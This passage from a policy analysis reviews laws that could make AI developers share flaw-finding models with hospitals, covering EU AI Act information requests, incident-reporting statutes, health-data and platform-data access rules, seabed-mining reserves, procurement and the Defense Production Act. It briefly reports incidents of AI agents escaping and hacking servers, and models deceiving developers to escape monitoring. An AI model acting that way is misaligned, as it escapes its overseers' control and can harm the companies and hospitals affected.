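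A better argument starts from article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale. If a model later goes on sale, or an earlier version is already on sale, the Commission can ask how the developer managed the risks while building it. People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a similar reason in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, saying that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's notification rule can also apply before a model is finished. As Pistillo and Stix point out, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for high-impact capabilities.

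Even the broadest reading of the Act would do little for the hospitals. It would let the Commission inspect an unreleased model and fine the developer for poor precautions. The Act's strongest measure, removing a model from the market, puts no pressure on a developer that is already withholding the model. No article lets the Commission order a developer to release a model, so ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for Mythos.

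### The first requests for information

The Commission began using its powers within a month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first requests in late August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

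Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates them to 24 August. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August. Huxiu describes 29 August as the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests, so the simplest explanation is that the AI Office sent them on the 24th and the news spread at the end of that week.

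The accounts also disagree about how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", while the note on Mondaq calls them legally binding. The note explains that for some AI systems the AI Office also supervises, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Article 91, which governs general-purpose models, makes no such distinction and requires the developer to supply the information. Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. On the wording of the Act, the recipients therefore had to answer, despite the requests' title.

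On safety, the Commission asked companies how they kept their models safe and secure, used outside experts to test them, and monitored them after release. It enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' accounts.

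On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, asking how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission asked these questions even though both companies had told it about their summer incidents before the public learned of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the reports had not given the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes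 com IA* (2026) reports. A duty to report therefore gives a pool records of only those incidents that companies have noticed.

By December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Legally, the Commission was still gathering information, although some earlier reports had called this an investigation.

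In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use every step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A pool would need the same capacity to check that a developer had delivered its quota. Enforcement draws political opposition, though. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

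### Free access for independent evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than the AI Act in opening models to people outside government. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares, but Meta has not.

Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models to check for systemic risks. This includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to any reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Signatories can provide access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They don't have to provide it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

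The Code protects evaluators in ways that would also suit a pool's users. A developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not sue evaluators or cut them off over their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing users' confidential data.

But the developer still chooses which evaluators get access. It has to publish its criteria for judging applications, but the Code creates no outside body that could admit an evaluator the developer has refused. "Adequate" is also vague enough to cover three evaluators or 30. The access is for studying the model's risks, so a hospital network looking for flaws in its own software would not qualify.

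Signatories must also arrange external evaluations of riskier models before release, unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Virkkunen has said that the AI Act itself requires companies to use outside experts for very capable models. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses, but does not require outsiders to do either. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough. The Commission may take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives signatories some reason to keep them.

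### Incident reports in California and New York

Incident-reporting laws come closer to collecting information that others could use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows the California law.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
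| EU AI Act, as the Code of Practice applies it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Whatever the authorities publish within the confidentiality rules |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
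| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual report |

California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophe the model caused, and it covers stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody might fall outside this definition, even though a hospital could learn a great deal from such an incident.

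The state laws reach further than the EU's on unreleased models. Developers in California must report incidents with these models, and the largest must also send regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Huxiu adds that California counts the computing power used to retrain a model towards the law's threshold and that an Illinois law expressly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment.

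California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, which encourages candour. But nobody has to warn other developers or hospitals, and an annual summary comes far too late for attack indicators to be useful. To serve a pool, the same report would have to be used for a fast warning as well as the yearly statistics. The penalty is also modest. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

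SB 53 also includes plans for a public pool of computing power, a cluster called CalCompute that would support safe and equitable AI, including research. The state set up a consortium to design it, but the work depends on funding from the legislature. Developers do not have to contribute computing capacity to it.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, has nearly all the parts of a pool. Private companies must supply data, a public body decides who may use it, and the law fixes the permitted uses. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but nobody yet knows how well it will work, because the duty to supply data for research starts only in March 2029 for most kinds of data and in 2031 for some others, such as genetic data.

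The duty covers "health data holders", which include hospitals, medical device makers and companies that offer wellness apps. Individual researchers and the smallest businesses are generally exempt. Holders must describe their datasets in a public catalogue, so applicants know what data they can request.

Suppose a research team wants to train a model that detects early signs of sepsis, using records from a private hospital chain and a maker of patient monitors. The team applies to its country's health data access body and explains its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. The regulation expressly allows research that trains and tests algorithms, including for commercial products, if it contributes to public health or better care. It forbids using the data to set insurance premiums or target advertising.

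The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take three more. If it grants a permit, it requests the data from the hospital chain and the device maker. They have three months to deliver, and the body can give them three more. The body then has two months to prepare the data, unless it announces a longer period. The team would wait about eight months if everyone met the normal deadlines, and 14 if the body used both extensions.

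The researchers work on the records inside a secure processing environment that the access body provides or supervises, and may take out only results that contain no personal data. The body supplies anonymised records if these are good enough for the purpose. Otherwise it replaces names with codes and keeps the key. Patients can opt out of having their data reused. The researchers must publish their results within 18 months of finishing.

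The team pays a fee based on the cost of handling its request, which can include the companies' cost of preparing the data. Countries can charge universities and small businesses less. The fee is not a market price for the data, and whether companies are entitled to more is a question of property rights.

A company can tell the access body that its data contains trade secrets, but it cannot withhold the data on that ground alone. The body must then protect the secrets, for example through a contract with the researchers, and can refuse access if it decides that no protection would be good enough.

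If a company obstructs a request or misses its deadline, the access body can charge it for each day of delay. A company that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose its own right to apply for data for up to five years, but must still supply data to others. Fines for breaching a data holder's duties can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For researchers who misuse the data, for instance by trying to identify patients, the maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent.

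The exclusion is a clever sanction because many suppliers of health data also want to use other companies' data. It would suit an exchange of incident records between AI developers, but it would put no pressure on a developer that supplied hospitals with a model and took nothing from the pool.

### Researcher access to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms and search engines, lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or to assess what the companies do about them. Detailed rules for requesting the data took effect in October 2025.

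Suppose a university team suspects that a platform's recommendation system steers fraudulent medical adverts towards older users. To get the platform's data, the team applies to the digital services coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU base (Ireland, for many American companies). The researchers must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it for the project. They must also disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge.

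The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a reasoned request. The request sets a deadline and describes how the researchers will get access, which may be through a secure environment. Article 40 does not provide for a fee to the platform.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data, or if supplying it would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator has 15 days to decide. The same rule could apply to a developer that refused to let a hospital use its strongest model. The developer would have to offer an alternative, such as searching for flaws itself and sending the hospital a list of them.

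Researchers do not need the coordinator's approval to get publicly visible data, such as public posts and their view counts. The platform must give them access to it without undue delay if they meet some of the same conditions. Both universities and non-profit organisations can use this route.

The Commission first enforced this part of article 40 against X, Elon Musk's social network. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One was that X had banned eligible researchers from collecting its public data independently and had unnecessarily obstructed their applications. The other two concerned its blue verification badges and its archive of adverts. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its data access and its archive. In February 2026, it challenged the decision in court.

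The fine shows that the Commission will punish a large American company for keeping researchers out, but it came almost two years after the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023. A ruling at the end of 2025 was too late for researchers who wanted to study an election in 2024, and a hospital could not wait two years for a model that finds flaws. The case is also weak evidence about internal data, since it concerned only what X showed the public.

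### What an AI pool statute could borrow

A legislature that wanted to guarantee hospitals access to a flaw-finding model could start with the Health Data Space's independent access body. Developers would have to list their qualifying models in a catalogue. The body would decide which hospitals could use them, and a developer could object to an applicant but could not refuse one on its own.

The health timetable would be much too slow, however. At the pace of Anthropic's releases, a hospital that waited eight months could receive permission to use an obsolete model. The body should therefore give each hospital a single approval that covers every model in the catalogue, including new versions as they are released. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its Defense Access tier within two days, which suggests that vetting need not take months.

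A statute could borrow the minimum standards for speed and capacity in the AI Act's implementing regulation, which would stop a developer from supplying the pool with a service too slow to use. It could also adopt the Code of Practice's ban on training on evaluators' tests and the Digital Services Act's short list of grounds for objecting.

None of these laws contains a quota, because they mostly cover data, which many users can share, or access for a few evaluators. For a model that runs on scarce chips, the legislature itself would have to reserve a share of capacity, such as 2 per cent, and give the access body a rule for busy periods.

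It would also need a stronger sanction than the AI Act's fine. In the earlier example, the set-aside cost the developer 1.6 per cent of its revenue a year, so within two years a developer that refused to supply anything would save more than the maximum fine of 3 per cent. The Health Data Space's daily penalties fit a continuing duty better, because they add up until the company delivers.

Developers could still avoid the duty by limiting where they sell. If the EU required them to share only the models they sold in Europe, a developer could keep its flaw-finding model in the United States, and European defenders might lose even the paid access they have now. The United States could apply the duty to American developers, but it could also write the law so that only American hospitals benefited. The EU could instead tie the duty to a developer's other European sales, so that a company that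 wanted to sell its chatbot in Europe would have to contribute its flaw-finding model too.

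## Permission to operate or sell in return for a share

If the EU told a developer to share its flaw-finding model or stop selling its chatbot in Europe, the developer could choose to stop selling. This choice distinguishes a condition on permission from a general statutory duty, such as a hospital chain's duty to supply records to the European Health Data Space.

A public body can make sharing a condition of a licence, market approval or public contract. To do this, it needs the power to refuse permission, but it doesn't need to own anything as valuable as WHO's virus samples. It can also withdraw permission if the company stops sharing. This works only while the company cannot get an equivalent permission elsewhere. States treated the seabed as the leading example of this method for more than 40 years, but deep-sea mining companies have found another source of permission.

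### Two mines, one for the pool

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, along with its minerals, is the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, to which all the treaty's parties belong. Most of the interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the seabed.

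Under Annex III, article 8, an applicant must present an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its data on both. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve, normally within 45 days, and the applicant can get a contract for the other.

Suppose a company surveys 120,000 square kilometres and splits the area in half. If it puts the best deposits in one half, the Authority can take that half, so the company does best by dividing the area fairly. The Authority gets a fair share without having to work out what the seabed is worth, and it also gets a survey that would have taken it a great deal of ship time.

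The reserved part goes either to developing countries and the companies they sponsor or to the Enterprise, the mining company that the Authority is supposed to run. For some other kinds of deposit, the Authority's rules let an applicant offer the Enterprise a stake in a joint venture instead of an area.

A company can apply only if a state sponsors it. The sponsor must be a party to the Convention and must be the state of nationality of the company or of those who control it. It must pass laws and supervise the company so that the company keeps to its contract. If the company still causes damage, the sponsor is not liable as long as it took reasonably appropriate measures. The company answers to the Authority under its contract and to the sponsor under national law.

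The pool has so far received areas of seabed but no money. The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and 17 contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover 1.23 million square kilometres, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. No company has yet applied to the Authority to start mining, and the Authority's members have not finished the mining rules. Some reserved areas have gone to small island states with foreign partners. For example, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores reserved areas through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor.

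### Why the duty to share technology disappeared

Under Annex III, article 5 of the 1982 text, a contractor also had to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved area could benefit from the same duty. A contractor could not use equipment obtained from others unless the owner promised in writing to supply the Enterprise too.

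Industrialised countries objected that this forced their companies to equip a competitor. The United States refused to sign the Convention, and most other countries with mining companies stayed out. By late 1993 the Convention had enough ratifications to enter into force a year later, but nearly all came from developing countries. The Authority would have had few members able to mine or to pay for it.

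The 1994 Agreement saved the Convention by changing its terms. It states that article 5 "shall not apply". The Enterprise must instead look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if it fails, the Authority can only ask contractors and their sponsors to cooperate. The Agreement kept the reserved areas. Most industrialised countries then joined the Convention, but the US Senate never approved American membership.

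Companies had good reason to object more to sharing their technology than to surveying a second area. The survey costs a known amount once, while a competitor that learns how a machine works can use the knowledge indefinitely. For the same reason, AI developers would probably object more to sharing their weights, which they can never get back, than to giving up a share of their computing capacity, which they can price.

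### The way round through Washington

The United States has its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress intended as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. Under it, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license US citizens and companies to explore the international seabed and then permit them to mine it. Applicants do not have to give up half of their area. Congress originally paired the law with a small tax on seabed minerals, meant to pay into an international revenue-sharing fund if the country joined a treaty, but the tax lapsed in 1990.

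In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining. Within days, The Metals Company's new American subsidiary applied to NOAA for two exploration licences and a mining permit. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The subsidiary did so the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of that area is also covered by its sister companies' exploration contracts with the Authority.

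NOAA argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which the United States never gave up because it did not join the Convention. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. Their best argument is that the ban on claiming the international seabed has become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The United States replies that a state that has objected since 1980 cannot have accepted the custom. No international court has ruled on this, and the United States might not accept such a ruling.

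The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, condemned unilateral mining as a breach of international law. The Authority cannot revoke an American permit, but it has some power over the sister companies. In July 2025, its Council asked for a report and recommendations on an inquiry into whether contractors were keeping to their contracts, according to a decision that Greenpeace (2026) quotes. The Authority can suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but this threat deters a contractor less once its parent company expects to mine under another government's permit.

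By late November 2026, NOAA had certified one exploration application from the company, covering about 122,000 square kilometres, but had not issued it a licence. Certification means that NOAA considers the applicant and its plans adequate. Two conservation groups sued over the certification in September, complaining that NOAA had not made the relevant documents public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

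The combined application was at an earlier stage. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify it, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If it does, an environmental impact statement and another round of public comments come next, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company hopes for a permit in early 2027. A NOAA official gave a more cautious deadline of 12 months for the first permit, and van Dyke took this as a firm commitment in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

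Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría count at least seven that have filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since April 2025. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, companies have requested or received from the United States about half as much area as the Authority has put under contract. Some of this area overlaps with areas the Authority was holding for developing countries, so the pool could lose what earlier applicants contributed.

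The Metals Company may still need the cooperation of parties to the Convention, because it is considering processing its cargo in overseas plants. The Convention forbids its parties to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. If the countries with those plants refused the cargo, the American permit would be worth less. The company also still has ties with the Authority. *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reports that in 2026 the company filed almost a decade of exploration data in the Authority's open database.

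### Approval to sell an AI model

No government appears to require developers to share with a public pool before they can sell an AI model. The EU's AI Act does not require general-purpose models to be approved before sale, and the Commission's power to restrict a model is meant to ensure safety and compliance. A legislature would have to create an approval requirement and then make sharing a condition of approval. Love recommended using approval in the same way for pandemic vaccines.

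Satellite television offers a precedent for reserving capacity in this way. Since 1992, US law has required satellite companies, as a condition of their authorisation, to set aside 4 to 7 per cent of their channels for non-commercial educational programmes, and the regulator chose 4 per cent. The companies cannot control the content of these programmes, and the law limits what they can charge for the channels. They can use the reserved channels themselves until an educational broadcaster wants them. A flaw-finding pool could adopt nearly all of these rules. Letting companies use scarce reserved chips until the pool needs them would keep them from standing idle. However, US constitutional law limits the conditions that a government can attach to a permit.

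The divide-and-choose method used for the seabed could also help. A developer that owed 2 per cent might divide its capacity into fifty lots of equal value, each with a fixed mix of models, speeds and hours, and let the pool's manager pick one. If the developer filled some lots with overnight hours on its oldest model, it would risk keeping those lots itself. The method is harder to apply to computing than to the seabed because the developer can quietly move chips between lots after the manager chooses, so the manager would still have to test the service.

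Approval is a good way to enforce equal timing. The regulator could let sales begin only once the pool's accounts work, which would give a developer eager to launch a reason to serve the hospitals quickly. But an official who wants the pool to get its share may be tempted to overlook a model's dangers. One office should therefore judge whether the model is safe, and another should negotiate the pool's share and check that the developer supplies it.

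### Public contracts and the Cloud and AI Development Act

Governments can apply similar pressure as customers, without banning anyone from the wider market. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would use public purchasing to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies, three of which control more than 70 per cent of the European market. The Commission proposed the Act on 3 June 2026, and it was still a proposal when European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reviewed it on 18 November. The Act would not apply until a year after entering into force.

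The Act would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services. Each government would assess which public activities help preserve public order, in sectors such as health, energy and defence, and choose the level each activity needs. Buyers for those activities could purchase only from providers at level 2 or above, while all other public bodies would need providers at level 1 or above.

| Level | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Protection against a foreign cut-off | Expected share of public-sector work |
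|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Little beyond keeping equipment and data in the EU | About 70 per cent |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | The provider must prevent foreign disruption and must not have to apply foreign sanctions or embargoes | About a fifth |
| 3 | Only from a country that the Commission has recognised | The same safeguards, plus EU citizens as staff | Most of the rest |
| 4 | No | Full European control, including of the software | About 1 per cent |

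The shares are the Commission's working assumptions, as reported by a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require a foreign-controlled provider at level 2 to show that it has taken legal, technical and organisational measures so that no foreign state or parent company can interrupt or degrade the service. It must also show that its foreign owners cannot oblige it to apply another country's sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures, unless EU or national law accepts them as legitimate. It also needs a plan for replacing software from outside the EU if a foreign government imposes restrictions.

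These provisions address the kind of order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June, nine days after the Commission published the proposal. But a promise to a European hospital does not override American law, so an American company would need a way to obey such an order without stopping the service, such as letting an independent European firm host the model. The US government might then forbid the company to send the weights to that firm. In that case, the condition would keep hospitals from relying on a service that could be cut off, but would not get them a better one.

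Level 1 requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. Such a reporting requirement might let a government learn of a hospital's weaknesses in time to exploit them.

The Act would not require a company to contribute anything to a pool. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* also notes that companies can operate in Europe without recognition. A provider without it would lose public customers but could keep private ones. The levels apply to cloud services rather than to AI models themselves, so they would affect a hosted flaw-finding model mainly through the service that runs it.

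The exceptions reduce the pressure on a company with a unique product. A public buyer could ignore the levels if no recognised provider offered a reasonable alternative, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Hospitals need these exceptions, but the developer of the only good flaw-finding model would know that hospitals could buy from it anyway.

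For innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry. The proposal suggests at most 15 points out of 120, and the criterion must not decide the contract. A buyer could award similar points to a developer that supplies a pool only if the criterion related to what the buyer is purchasing. A hospital could score a bidder on how well it would protect that hospital, but could hardly score it on free access for hospitals elsewhere.

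Joint purchasing would avoid this difficulty. The Act would let the Commission buy AI systems and cloud services for public bodies across the EU, once at least two member states had signed an agreement with it. It could resell what it bought or, in exceptional circumstances, donate it. The Commission could buy a block of flaw-finding capacity and manage it as a pool, distributing it to hospitals by stated rules. This would cost the public more, but the developer would have little reason to refuse because it would be paid a negotiated price instead of giving up a share.

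### Conditions on publicly funded computing

A developer that wants public money for a data centre also needs a government's agreement, but the texts require little in return. Under the proposed Act, the Commission could designate a data centre as a strategic project, which would help it to get EU funding. The project must meet at least two of five criteria. One is direct support for public services such as healthcare and security. The others concern sustainability or innovation, the electricity grid, European chips and local shortages of computing capacity. An operator could therefore qualify on the grid and chip criteria without supporting public services. The Commission could withdraw the designation from a project that stopped meeting the criteria. If the Act made support for public services compulsory, the Commission could use this power against an operator that failed to provide the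 support it had promised.

A 2021 EU regulation on shared supercomputers goes further by giving the EU a share of each machine's computing time in proportion to what it paid towards the machine. The EU allocates this pool of computing time to researchers and companies. But the EU pays for its share, and the regulation does not give it a share of the models that users train on the machines.

The proposed Act also provides for a pool called the EuroCloud Federation, in which public bodies would lend one another spare computing capacity and could charge only the extra cost of sharing it. Participation would be voluntary, and private companies could not take part directly, so the Federation could give the hospitals computing capacity to run a model but could not obtain the model for them.

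### When would a company rather leave?

A company will accept a condition if supplying the pool costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving. In the earlier example, a developer with $18.25 billion in annual sales gave up $292 million a year by setting aside 2 per cent of its tokens. If it would lose 30 cents of profit for every dollar of sales it abandoned, a country that demanded the full set-aside would need to account for about 5.3 per cent of the developer's sales to make staying worthwhile.

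| Who demands the 2 per cent set-aside | Share of the developer's sales | Profit lost by leaving | Cost of staying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small country | 1 per cent | $55 million | $292 million | Leave |
| A medium-sized country | 4 per cent | $219 million | $292 million | Leave |
| Three medium-sized countries with one pool | 12 per cent | $657 million | $292 million | Stay |
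| A large bloc | 20 per cent | $1,095 million | $292 million | Stay |

The three medium-sized countries succeed only because they ask for a single contribution between them. If each asked for its own 2 per cent, the developer would owe $876 million and would be better off leaving all three.

Leaving costs the developer less than the table shows when chips are scarce, because it can sell the freed tokens to customers waiting elsewhere. If it left the large bloc and sold three-quarters of those tokens, it would lose about $274 million, slightly less than the set-aside costs, so it would leave. Several large markets together have more influence than their combined sales suggest, mainly because the developer has few other customers to turn to when they all impose the condition.

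A small country could instead ask for 2 per cent of the tokens sold in its own territory. That would cost the developer about $3 million a year, far less than the $55 million it earns there, so the developer would probably stay. But the pool would receive only 2 billion tokens a day, enough to search one hospital network thoroughly.

A developer that expects twenty countries to copy the first and demand their own shares may leave the first market, even at a loss, to discourage the rest. A treaty that fixed one total contribution would remove much of that reason to leave. The developer could also withdraw only its flaw-finding model, unless the condition covered all its sales.

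A government that drives out a developer also hurts its own country, because hospitals that were already paying for the developer's model lose access to it. The developer knows this and may doubt that the government would carry out a threat to ban the company, especially if local businesses also depend on the model.

### The objection of discrimination

Foreign companies are likely to argue that such a condition is protectionist. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, makes this case against the Commission's proposal in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). It says the proposal excludes trusted providers because of where they are headquartered, and that no major technology-producing country could meet the test for recognition at level 3. Recognition requires, among other things, that a country have no power to make providers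 disrupt their service.

In response, the proposal's preamble cites the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which normally forbids its members, including the EU and the United States, to favour domestic bidders for the contracts it covers. It exempts measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The Commission argues that dependence on a few foreign providers exposes public services to espionage, sabotage and political pressure.

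The exception is convincing for a police database or a hospital's emergency systems, particularly after the events of June. It is much less convincing for the points awarded for using European technology, which look like industrial policy. Critics also disagree about whether the proposal would shut anyone out. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) conclude that the proposal would probably preserve the status quo, since level 1 covers most public work and level 2 still leaves room for the large American companies.

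The procurement agreement's ban on "offsets" is a further obstacle to a pool condition. Offsets are conditions that encourage local development, such as licensing technology or using domestic content. Requiring the winning bidder to also give the buyer's own industries free access could count as an offset. Access for hospitals in many countries, for defence only, would be easier to justify as a safety measure.

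When a government attaches the condition to market approval instead, other trade rules apply. Several trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, restrict governments from demanding a program's source code before allowing its sale. Companies might argue that a demand for weights is similar, but hosted access does not require the developer to hand over weights or source code. The condition should depend on what a model can do and apply equally to French and American developers. If only American companies had models that powerful, they could still complain that the rule singled them out in practice. The government's reply would be stronger if it had based the threshold on evidence about dangerous capabilities before it knew whose models would cross it.

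## Compulsion in emergencies and against dominant firms

An order from the state where a developer has its staff and servers is harder to avoid than a condition on market access, which the developer can escape by staying out of the market. Governments have three powers that could make a particular company share a model without its consent. In an emergency, they can order the company to serve them first, or they can let other firms use its patented inventions. If the company dominates a market, a competition authority or court can order it to supply firms it has turned away.

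No government appears to have used any of these powers to supply an AI model to a public pool. In February 2026, the US government threatened to use its emergency supply powers against Anthropic, but for military purposes.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The US Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the two main powers in Title I of the Act.

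A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for something the company already sells. Agencies place these orders regularly, including for software. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has sold all of tomorrow's capacity and the government orders 200 billion tokens. The developer must serve the government first and make some other customers wait, but the Act protects it from their claims for damages. The government pays the normal price, so a priority order costs the developer much less than the 2 per cent set-aside.

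The government can also compel a company to accept a new contract, or allocate its goods and services among users. It rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

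The President can use Title I whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a wave of attacks on hospitals could qualify without a war. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

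Congress may narrow these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September. A draft stopgap funding law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. The law passed in early September and funds the government until 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so the powers will probably last at least until then.

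### Does the Act cover a hosted or modified model?

Hosted access is the easiest thing to order, because the Act covers services and developers already sell it. A modified model is much harder to order, because Commerce Department rules by default let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Some agencies believe they can still make companies accept contracts for new products, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Courts may agree, because they are sceptical when the government claims vast powers from ambiguous wording.

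Rozenshtein analyses the first three demands below, and the same reasoning extends to the fourth.

| Demand | Argument for the government | Argument for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for hosted access | The developer already sells this service | Little, if the government accepts the usual terms |
| The same model without the developer's usage restrictions | The model is unchanged, and the President can set conditions when he allocates a service | The restrictions are part of the service, and no customer can buy it without them |
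| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This is a new product, and training choices may be protected speech |
| A copy of the weights | The weights already exist | The developer sells the use of the model, not copies of it |

Forcing a company to retrain a model resembles what the FBI wanted from Apple in 2015 and 2016, when it asked courts to make the company write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, but courts might still hesitate to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

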